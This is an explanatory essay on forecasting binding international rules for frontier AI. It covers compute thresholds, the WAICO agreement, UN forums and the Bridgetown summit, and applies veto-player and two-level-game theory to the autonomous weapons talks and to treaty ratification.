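# Forecasting binding international rules on frontier AI

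## What a binding rule on frontier AI is, and which bodies could make one

Governments and AI companies discuss rules for the most capable AI models in about ten international bodies. They have produced declarations, codes and pledges, but hardly anything that legally binds states. Forecasting binding rules means estimating whether that will change, when, and what the rules would look like. These forecasts draw on treaty law, research into how negotiations end, and the record of earlier treaties.

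Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that fit the term change every few months, which makes it hard to define in law. Governments at the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, settled for a description in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which refers to systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". Lawmakers need something they can measure, and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and a Biden-era US order required reports above 10^26. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

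Compute is only a first filter. It tends to rise with capability, and regulators can detect and count it, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. One of the treaty proposals therefore has its parties meet at least once a year to revise the compute threshold, and other researchers want a revision every couple of months. A forecast has to allow for the fact that states signing such a treaty would be accepting both a rule and a procedure for changing it.

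A binding rule is one that its parties must follow by law. Soft law covers agreed texts without legal force, such as declarations, codes and voluntary commitments. The Bletchley Declaration is soft law, and so are the White House Accord and the Paris Call, two pledges that AI companies joined in autumn 2026.

### From agreed text to law

A treaty becomes law in four steps. First, negotiators adopt the final wording under their forum's decision rule. Adoption does not oblige anyone to carry out the treaty. Second, a government signs the treaty to endorse it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must then not defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. Third, the state ratifies the treaty, accepting it as binding, often after a vote in its legislature. Some governments use a simpler procedure called acceptance, which has the same legal effect. Finally,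 the treaty enters into force and becomes law between the states that have ratified it. The text sets the condition for this, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, is partway through this sequence. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories, alongside Russia, Brazil, Serbia and others. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to a Chinese government notice in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

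China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement, rather than ratifying it, the same month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing (Tatar-inform, *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*). On 10 November the organisation was still preparing to operate (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The first ratification came about fifteen months after the proposal. That is quick, but China both proposed the agreement and ratified it first, and the agreement as reported creates an organisation without limiting anyone's models.

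### What "binding" covers

Three features of a rule matter about as much as its legal force: how precisely it states the duty, whether anyone independent checks compliance, and whom it binds. In practice, a rule that is strong in one of these respects may be weak in another.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention has legal force, and *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it the first binding international agreement on AI. The article notes that the convention's core terms, such as oversight and transparency, are vague and that each signatory interprets them for itself. A rule can also be precise without being binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new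 model before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

Oversight ranges from none, through self-reporting, to inspectors who can stop a project. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty at the strictest end of this range. It would require audits of every model above a compute threshold and give a network of national AI safety institutes the authority to pause development.

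Treaties bind states, and states then bind companies through national law. Which states join a treaty therefore matters more than how many do. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A treaty with 150 parties that included neither country would directly govern about a tenth of that capacity. It could still have some effect, because its parties could make compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

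"Will there be an AI treaty?" can mean several things, and someone who answers with a single probability has probably not decided which one they are forecasting. If any binding agreement about AI counts, the answer has been yes since 2024. The WAICO agreement looks likely to enter into force, with China and Russia already committed. But in early December 2026, no one was publicly negotiating a treaty that would set a precise limit on frontier models, provide for outside inspection and bind both the United States and China.

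### Where rules could be made

The UN General Assembly has the widest membership, with 193 states. Its resolutions are recommendations to governments, though it can also adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. So far it has created two forums on AI, neither of which can bind anyone. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations, arguing that this would politicise the evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society. The Assembly set it up by consensus, according to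 EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who meet in Geneva, can adopt binding protocols, but their AI talks cover autonomous weapons, not frontier models. They have just extended those talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

WAICO has two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out (SESEC, *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*). The law professor Magliveras (2026) raises the possibility that WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. Rules could then take effect much sooner, because members would not need to ratify each one. This remains conjecture. WAICO has yet to start work, and the United States is not a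 member.

Talks between the United States and China involve the fewest parties and the most computing power. At a summit in Washington in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. President Trump said afterwards that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined exchanges on testing models before release and on preserving human control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) observed. ("SI" is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

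Standards bodies write technical specifications, which stay voluntary until a law or a contract requires them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted a standard for benchmarking foundation models in March 2025, and a Chinese state-backed academy leads the effort to turn it into a working test system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that an ITU official called standards the most practical entry point for cooperation. If so, a binding rule may later take its technical details from a benchmark drafted in a standards workshop. Chinese organisations have planned more for these workshops than Western ones have.

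The G7 and the AI summits produce declarations. The G7 leaders adopted nine at Évian in June 2026. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. The AI summits began at Bletchley, and one was held in India in February 2026 (Global Network Initiative, *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026).

| Body | Members | How it decides | Power to bind | Status, early December 2026 | Sources |
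|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority or two-thirds vote; often consensus | Resolutions on AI do not bind; it can adopt a treaty text for states to ratify | Has created the Panel and the Dialogue; the Secretary-General has asked states to start talks on a risk framework | EJIL: Talk! |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Writes reports; does not negotiate | None | Preliminary report out in July 2026; three-year remit | Tanner and colleagues, EIN Presswire |
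| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members, companies and civil society | No vote; co-chairs write a summary | None | First session July 2026; second in New York, May 2027 | Tanner and colleagues |
| Weapons convention (Geneva) | 128 parties | Consensus | Protocols bind the states that accept them | Autonomous weapons talks run to 2028 | AP |
| Council of Europe | 46 states; others may join its AI convention | Committee of Ministers adopts texts, by two-thirds if it votes | Conventions bind the states that ratify | AI convention open for signature since 2024 | *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* |
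| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Leaders' consensus | None | Nine declarations at Évian, June 2026 | Tanner and colleagues |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Each state chooses whether to sign | None | Latest in the main series: India, February 2026 | Global Network Initiative |
| WAICO (China-led) | 38 founding members | Council | Founding treaty binds members once in force; power to issue binding rules uncertain | China has ratified, Russia has accepted; not yet fully operating | Yicai, Magliveras |
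| US–China talks | Two states | Both must agree | Could conclude a binding agreement; none on frontier AI so far | Incident channel agreed in September; unclear in mid-November whether it worked | CBS News, VOA |
| Standards bodies (ITU, IEC) | States, national committees and companies | Mainly consensus | None directly; laws and contracts can make standards compulsory | New ITU groups on robots and on the identity of AI agents | Stokel-Walker |

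People close to these bodies are mostly pessimistic about binding rules. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told a panel in July that genuinely binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the present political climate. He expects national rules with global effects instead. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reaches a similar view. It argues that states relying on AI for growth will not accept rules that slow it down, and that rivals cannot trust each other to hold back. It adds that a serious AI crisis could change this quickly, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and a forecast would have to account for the chance of such a crisis.

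### The first Global Dialogue

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk! reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. All 193 UN member states had a seat, but by either count some did not attend. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries present had never taken part in a discussion of AI before.

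The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss cooperation, share practices and lessons, and keep the discussion open and inclusive, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* page. Nobody came to negotiate a text. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

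The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but neither Japan's statement nor the joint statement of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. EJIL: Talk! concludes that access to the technology is the only recurring theme that could yield commitments, and that the statements contain very little about a forum for threats to peace and security.

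The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary, reproduced on the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, that lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has promise as well as risks; gaps in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions frontier models or a legal instrument. Participants in a Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Assembly has mandated only one more session of the forum.

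### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, citing AFP, and Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) both report that he called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent and credible oversight. But dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes him asking states only to "begin discussions" on such a framework. The difference matters to a forecaster because states could easily begin discussions by November 2027, but finishing a framework with independent oversight by then would be much harder.

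Neither version includes a call for a treaty. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the summit that the framework is a structure on which countries can build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists the proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. On the dimensions above, this is a proposal for oversight with no legal force, and its precision is not yet settled.

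The summit had no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for regional pools of AI chips. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the final text as a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres wants about three billion dollars in initial pledges for a capacity fund, but the text names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

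Elsewhere, thirty-two states and the European Commission have signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models, which Gill cited as a sign of momentum. States could also discuss such controls before the deadline in May 2027, when the second Dialogue meets alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which UN members first promised to hold a Dialogue. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to press states to meet the deadline. Guterres said he would advise that person to pay particular attention to the control of AI.

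## How decision rules create vetoes

Some forum would have to adopt a framework of the kind Guterres wants, and that forum's decision rule would determine who could block it. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the standard model of vetoes in a 1995 article and then in a book, *Veto Players* (2002). He wrote about national politics, but his reasoning also applies to treaty talks.

A veto player is an actor who must agree before the status quo can change. In national politics that may be a president, a chamber of parliament or a coalition party. In a negotiation that requires unanimity, every state is a veto player. The model shows how much change a given set of veto players allows.

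### The spatial model

The model treats each possible policy as a point on a line. Every party has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and it judges other policies by their distance from that point. Call the ideal point x, the status quo q and the proposal y. The party accepts y if y is at least as close to x as q is:

|y − x| ≤ |q − x|

Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, use the example of a party that wants a tax rate of 50% when the current rate is 40%. The party would accept any rate from 40% to 60%, because none of these is further from its ideal than the current rate. In general, a party that wants more than the status quo will go no higher than 2x − q, where x is its ideal and q is the status quo.

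The acceptable set is the range of outcomes that enough parties accept to satisfy the decision rule, so changing the decision rule can change the set. In an invented example, five parties are negotiating how strict a rule on frontier AI should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The status quo is 10, and all five want something stricter.

| Party | Ideal point | Accepts if the status quo is 10 | Accepts if the status quo is 0 |
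|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 to 30 | 0 to 40 |
| B | 35 | 10 to 60 | 0 to 70 |
| C | 40 | 10 to 70 | 0 to 80 |
| D | 60 | 10 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| E | 70 | 10 to 100 | 0 to 100 |

Under unanimity, a proposal has to fall inside all five ranges, so nothing above 30 can pass. A alone sets that limit. If four votes out of five are enough, the others can outvote A, and the limit rises to 60, the most that B will accept. Requiring only three votes raises it to 70, C's maximum, so most of the increase comes from removing A's veto.

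The unanimity limit also depends on the status quo. If the status quo were 0, A would be further from its ideal and would accept stricter rules to leave it, so the limit would rise to 40. Weaker existing rules therefore make a stricter agreement possible. Existing rules on frontier AI could weaken if governments repealed them or if they no longer suited new models. A serious accident would probably move the ideal points instead.

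Adding a veto player can shrink the acceptable set but never enlarge it. Suppose a sixth party, F, joins the talks under unanimity, with the status quo at 10. If F wants 80, the limit stays at 30, because F accepts everything that A accepts. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", according to the notes on his book at adambrown.info. If F wants 12, the limit falls to 14. If F wants 5, it prefers the status quo to anything stricter, so nothing stricter can pass, even though the other five want it.

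Tsebelis also predicts less change when veto players move apart. If all five parties wanted 45, the average of their positions, they could agree on anything up to 80. Because their positions range from 20 to 70, they cannot agree on anything above 30. On a single line, though, only some moves change the unanimity limit. If E moved from 70 to 95, for example, the limit would still be 30.

The number of parties is a poor guide to how hard agreement will be. Talks between the United States and China involve only two veto players, but they will not produce stricter rules if either government thinks present rules are already strict enough.

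The model is better at ruling out outcomes than at predicting which one will occur. As *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains, models of this type are meant to predict how probable a change is, not which policy will replace the old one. In the example, anything between 10 and 30 could pass under unanimity, and the result depends partly on who makes the proposal. The pure theory also assumes, as Ganghof and Schulze note, that everyone has complete information and cares only about the policy. Real delegations hide their limits, and they sometimes accept a text they dislike to avoid blame for blocking it.

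### Consensus, unanimity and voting

Consensus differs from unanimity because of that reluctance to take the blame. Unanimity requires every participant to say yes, whereas a text passes by consensus if nobody formally objects, so a government with mild doubts can stay silent without going on record in favour. Suppose A would tolerate a result up to five points further from its ideal than the status quo to avoid being the only objector. The limit under consensus would be 35 instead of 30.

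Under a consensus rule, an objection's effect depends on who raises it, even though every state formally has the same veto. At the 2010 climate conference in Cancún, the chair declared a consensus while Bolivia was still protesting. It is hard to imagine a chair doing that to the United States or Russia in arms talks. A forecaster should therefore give much more weight to the vetoes of states that the others cannot ignore.

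Voting removes the individual veto, but bodies that can vote often avoid it. The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote. One reason is that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. In the example, C, D and E could adopt a rule of 70 by vote, but A and B would stay out. A UN conference adopted the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, but no state that has nuclear weapons has joined. Governments also know that they will sometimes be in the minority, so even members of a large majority may want to preserve the habit of not outvoting anyone.

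A habit of deciding by consensus can come to work like a rule, as it has in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. The only sentence on decision-making in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) refers the parties to Article 8 of the convention and mentions neither consensus nor voting. In practice the parties decide everything by consensus, including their agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has moved "from an aspiration to a requirement". Løvold adds that many other forums let a majority settle procedural disputes, but the CCW does not.

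### The autonomous weapons talks

Lethal autonomous weapons are systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Talks about them are a useful test for forecasters because they concern AI, include the main military powers, and have a record going back to 2014.

The CCW, a framework treaty from 1980, was designed for this kind of problem, since its parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, according to the treaty text in the International Committee of the Red Cross' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). The parties banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, and in 2003 they adopted a protocol on unexploded and abandoned munitions after two years of expert work. They reached consensus both times, but they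 have not adopted a new protocol since.

Governments referred the question of autonomous weapons to a group of experts in 2017. Over the next two years, the group adopted eleven guiding principles, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The review conference of December 2021 failed to agree on anything stronger. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding limits, that the American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text, and that the conference sent the subject back to the experts. Switzerland complained afterwards that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block changes.

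In 2023 the parties gave the group the new task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a United Nations record. The word "instrument" matters because it covers both a treaty and a voluntary code. The group finished in September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus.

Meanwhile the treaty's supporters were collecting votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution asking the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on them to advance to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were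 among those that abstained, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reported.

Those 163 votes overstate the support for a binding rule, because the resolution also said "instrument", which need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Just over 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A forecaster who starts from 163 mistakes support for talks for support for a treaty. Even if all 163 had supported a treaty, that would not have been enough in Geneva, where any party to the convention can block a decision. The five opponents included at least three parties, the United States, Russia and Israel.

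### The November 2026 review conference

Before the parties met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the United States and Russia had earlier made clear that they preferred discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding text.

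The first dispute was over who could speak. Russia wanted to limit observers, which include the European Union, the Red Cross and campaign groups, to one speaking slot at the end of the day, and to end that slot if any party complained that an observer was being political. The EU had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Similar Russian objections in 2024 had forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

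Two smaller CCW meetings in the week before the review conference ended without adopting agendas. When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too. Several formal meetings were cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and delegates spent much of the week in closed informal sessions. When even the agenda needs consensus, a state can use up the time meant for a decision without arguing against the decision.

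*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Magnus Løvold favours a treaty and writes for Lex International, an advocacy group, so his judgements deserve somewhat less weight. The sequence of drafts he reports is more useful. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028, but successive drafts then weakened the wording.

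| When | What the states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October, Schialer's draft | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
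| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

The majority made nearly all the concessions, as one would expect when it wanted change and the other side was content with the status quo. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority," and insisted that delegates could not leave empty-handed. The majority chose a weak mandate over none, although Stop Killer Robots had urged states in advance to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol.

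It is harder to explain why Russia, which could have blocked everything, didn't do so in the end. One possible reason is that the final text required it to give up almost nothing. The experts may recommend in 2028 that the instrument be a binding protocol, but they work by consensus, so Russia can refuse again. Russia may also have wanted to avoid being the only country to wreck the conference. The outcome fits either explanation.

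It is also unclear how many vetoes there were. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* quotes a diplomat who said only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations, but in the same report Meyer says "nobody's innocent" and suggests that other countries stood behind Russia. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president, Julien Thöni, said several delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that argued for a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European and NATO states were open to a protocol.

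This is an example of what Tsebelis calls absorption. While Russia objects, nobody else with similar views has to. In the five-party example, removing A's veto raises the limit from 30 to 60. But if a quiet sixth party with an ideal point of 22 also has a veto, removing A's raises the limit only to 34. A forecast of what would happen if Russia changed its mind therefore depends on where the United States would then stand. November's talks give little evidence of that, because the United States never had to block the text alone. Diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for a way to reach consensus.

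Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Løvold concludes that the United States and Russia obtained a veto over any later move to binding rules in the CCW. Both descriptions are accurate, since the mandate permits a protocol by 2028 but does not change the positions that prevented one in 2026. A binding CCW protocol by that date therefore looks unlikely unless one of those governments changes course.

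Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. They still had not agreed to negotiate one when he set the Bridgetown deadline, two days after the conference ended.

### Leaving the forum

States in the majority can avoid a veto by moving negotiations to a forum where the objectors have no veto, and the CCW itself provides one way to do this. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a conference to negotiate it if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties, and counted 66 that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

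So there may have been enough votes to start negotiations, but nobody had used the procedure by the end of the review conference. This may be partly because some states that were ready to negotiate with everyone were not ready to do so over Russian and American objections. A majority vote to convene a conference would also leave open how that conference would adopt a text.

States can also get around a blocked consensus by taking a treaty to a vote in the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. That worked quickly because the text was finished and only a few states objected. There is no finished treaty text on autonomous weapons to put to a vote.

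The most ambitious option is to start a new process, and campaigners usually cite landmines as the precedent. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa to sign a complete ban, and in December 1997 more than 120 did. At the negotiating conference in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance. The United States withdrew after the other states refused the exceptions it had asked for. Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions in 2007, after the CCW's parties had failed to agree on negotiations, and states signed a treaty in December 2008. Each treaty took less than two years from launch to signature, while CCW talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than twelve years without a negotiating mandate.

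Both treaties are precise and binding. About 160 states are parties to the mine ban and about 110 to the cluster munitions ban, and members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

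The absence of the large military powers has also weakened some members' commitment. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban since 2025, citing the threat from Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty may hold for decades and then lose the members that feel most threatened by a neighbour outside it.

Even so, outsiders act as if such treaties affect them. CCW protocols are optional, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. Their resistance to a mandate suggests that they expected a protocol to harm their interests even if they stayed out, perhaps by stigmatising weapons they mean to use or by putting pressure on their allies.

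The five-party example gives a rough way to judge when leaving is worthwhile. If A stays in and keeps its veto, the best the group can do is a rule of 30 that covers everyone. If the other four leave, they can agree on 60, while A remains at 10. The two options can be compared by their average strictness, with each rule weighted by the share of the activity it governs. If A accounts for 20% of the activity, the average after the split is 50, which is above 30. If A accounts for 75%, the average is 22.5, and the others would have done better to settle for 30. The two options are equal when A's share is 60%.

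Leaving made sense for landmines because dozens of countries held them, and destroying any stockpile helped regardless of what the great powers did. Computing power for frontier AI is much more concentrated. The United States has roughly 75% of it, so a treaty without the United States would cover only about 25%, below the 60% threshold. This calculation assumes, however, that A would accept 30. If A would accept nothing above the status quo, the others lose nothing by going ahead without it, even if their rule covers only a quarter of the computing power.

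## Vetoes after adoption: signature, ratification and entry into force

States that adopt a text, whether by consensus or after leaving a blocked forum, still have to ratify it. Each has its own procedure, which can give a veto to people who took no part in the negotiations, such as senators or party leaders.

### Two-level games

In a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a game on two levels. Negotiators bargain with each other abroad, and each needs approval at home. Those who must approve the treaty at home can usually only accept or reject it, because any amendment would reopen the talks. A country will therefore ratify a treaty only if every domestic actor with a veto finds the text acceptable. Negotiators know this, so the need for ratification influences the text long before anyone votes on it.

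Putnam also argued that tight limits at home can strengthen a negotiator, an idea he took from the economist Thomas Schelling. A diplomat who can truthfully say that parliament would reject a proposal has a good reason not to concede. Suppose two governments are bargaining over how strict a rule should be, again on a scale from 0 to 100. The first wants weak rules but would accept up to 40, and the second would accept nothing below 15. If they split the difference, they agree on 27.5. If the first country's legislature will ratify nothing above 25, splitting the difference gives 20, which suits the first government better. But a tighter limit also makes a deal less likely. If the legislature would ratify nothing above 12, the two countries could not agree on any rule.

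American negotiators used this tactic in the 1970s, when they warned Panama that any canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. The Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 with 68 votes each. But *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), a volume of case studies that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and that doing so seldom worked.

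Simon Hug and Thomas König (2002) found better support for Putnam in the talks on the EU's 1997 Amsterdam Treaty. Governments dropped about half of the issues in the draft, and the governments that faced the toughest ratification hurdles at home were the most successful at removing what they disliked.

Governments find it harder to use a domestic limit to obtain something from other states. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set new emission limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. The vote was public, but the Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, still set no limits for developing countries, and no president sent it to the Senate.

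### Approval in Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. In 2012 the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed with 61 votes in favour and 38 against. Many treaties never reach a vote because presidents hold back those they expect the Senate to reject.

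Presidents can avoid the two-thirds rule with an executive agreement, which binds the country internationally as a treaty does. More than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War have taken this form. Some rest on a law that both houses of Congress pass by ordinary majorities, and others on powers the president already has. Barack Obama joined the Minamata Convention on mercury in 2013 without a Senate vote, on the ground that US law already covered its duties. Such commitments are easier to undo. Obama also accepted the Paris climate agreement on his own authority, and the United States has since left it, rejoined and left again.

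How the United States could join an agreement on frontier AI would depend on what the agreement required. A president could probably promise by executive agreement to warn China about AI incidents, since only the government would have to act. A cap on training compute would require legal power over private developers, which would probably take a new law from Congress.

The Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, authorises talks, and the Commission conducts them. The European Parliament must then consent to most important agreements. The Council makes the final decision, usually by a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the population.

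The EU followed this route to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, taking just over twenty months from signature. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) opened the approval process on 3 June 2025, nine months after the EU had signed. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) followed on 21 April, and the EU ratified on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

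The EU can ratify a treaty alone only when the subject falls within its own powers. If the treaty also covers matters that belong to the member states, all 27 normally have to ratify it as well. The EU's trade agreement with Canada was one such treaty. Belgium's Wallonia region held up the signing in October 2016, and some national parliaments had still not ratified the agreement eight years later. National security belongs to the member states, so a frontier AI treaty that limited military or intelligence uses would probably need all 27 ratifications.

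China's procedure has fewer independent vetoes. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties by a majority of its members, and the cabinet can approve lesser agreements itself. The Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand, so the result is seldom in doubt. The Standing Committee ratified the WAICO agreement less than four months after the signing in Shanghai.

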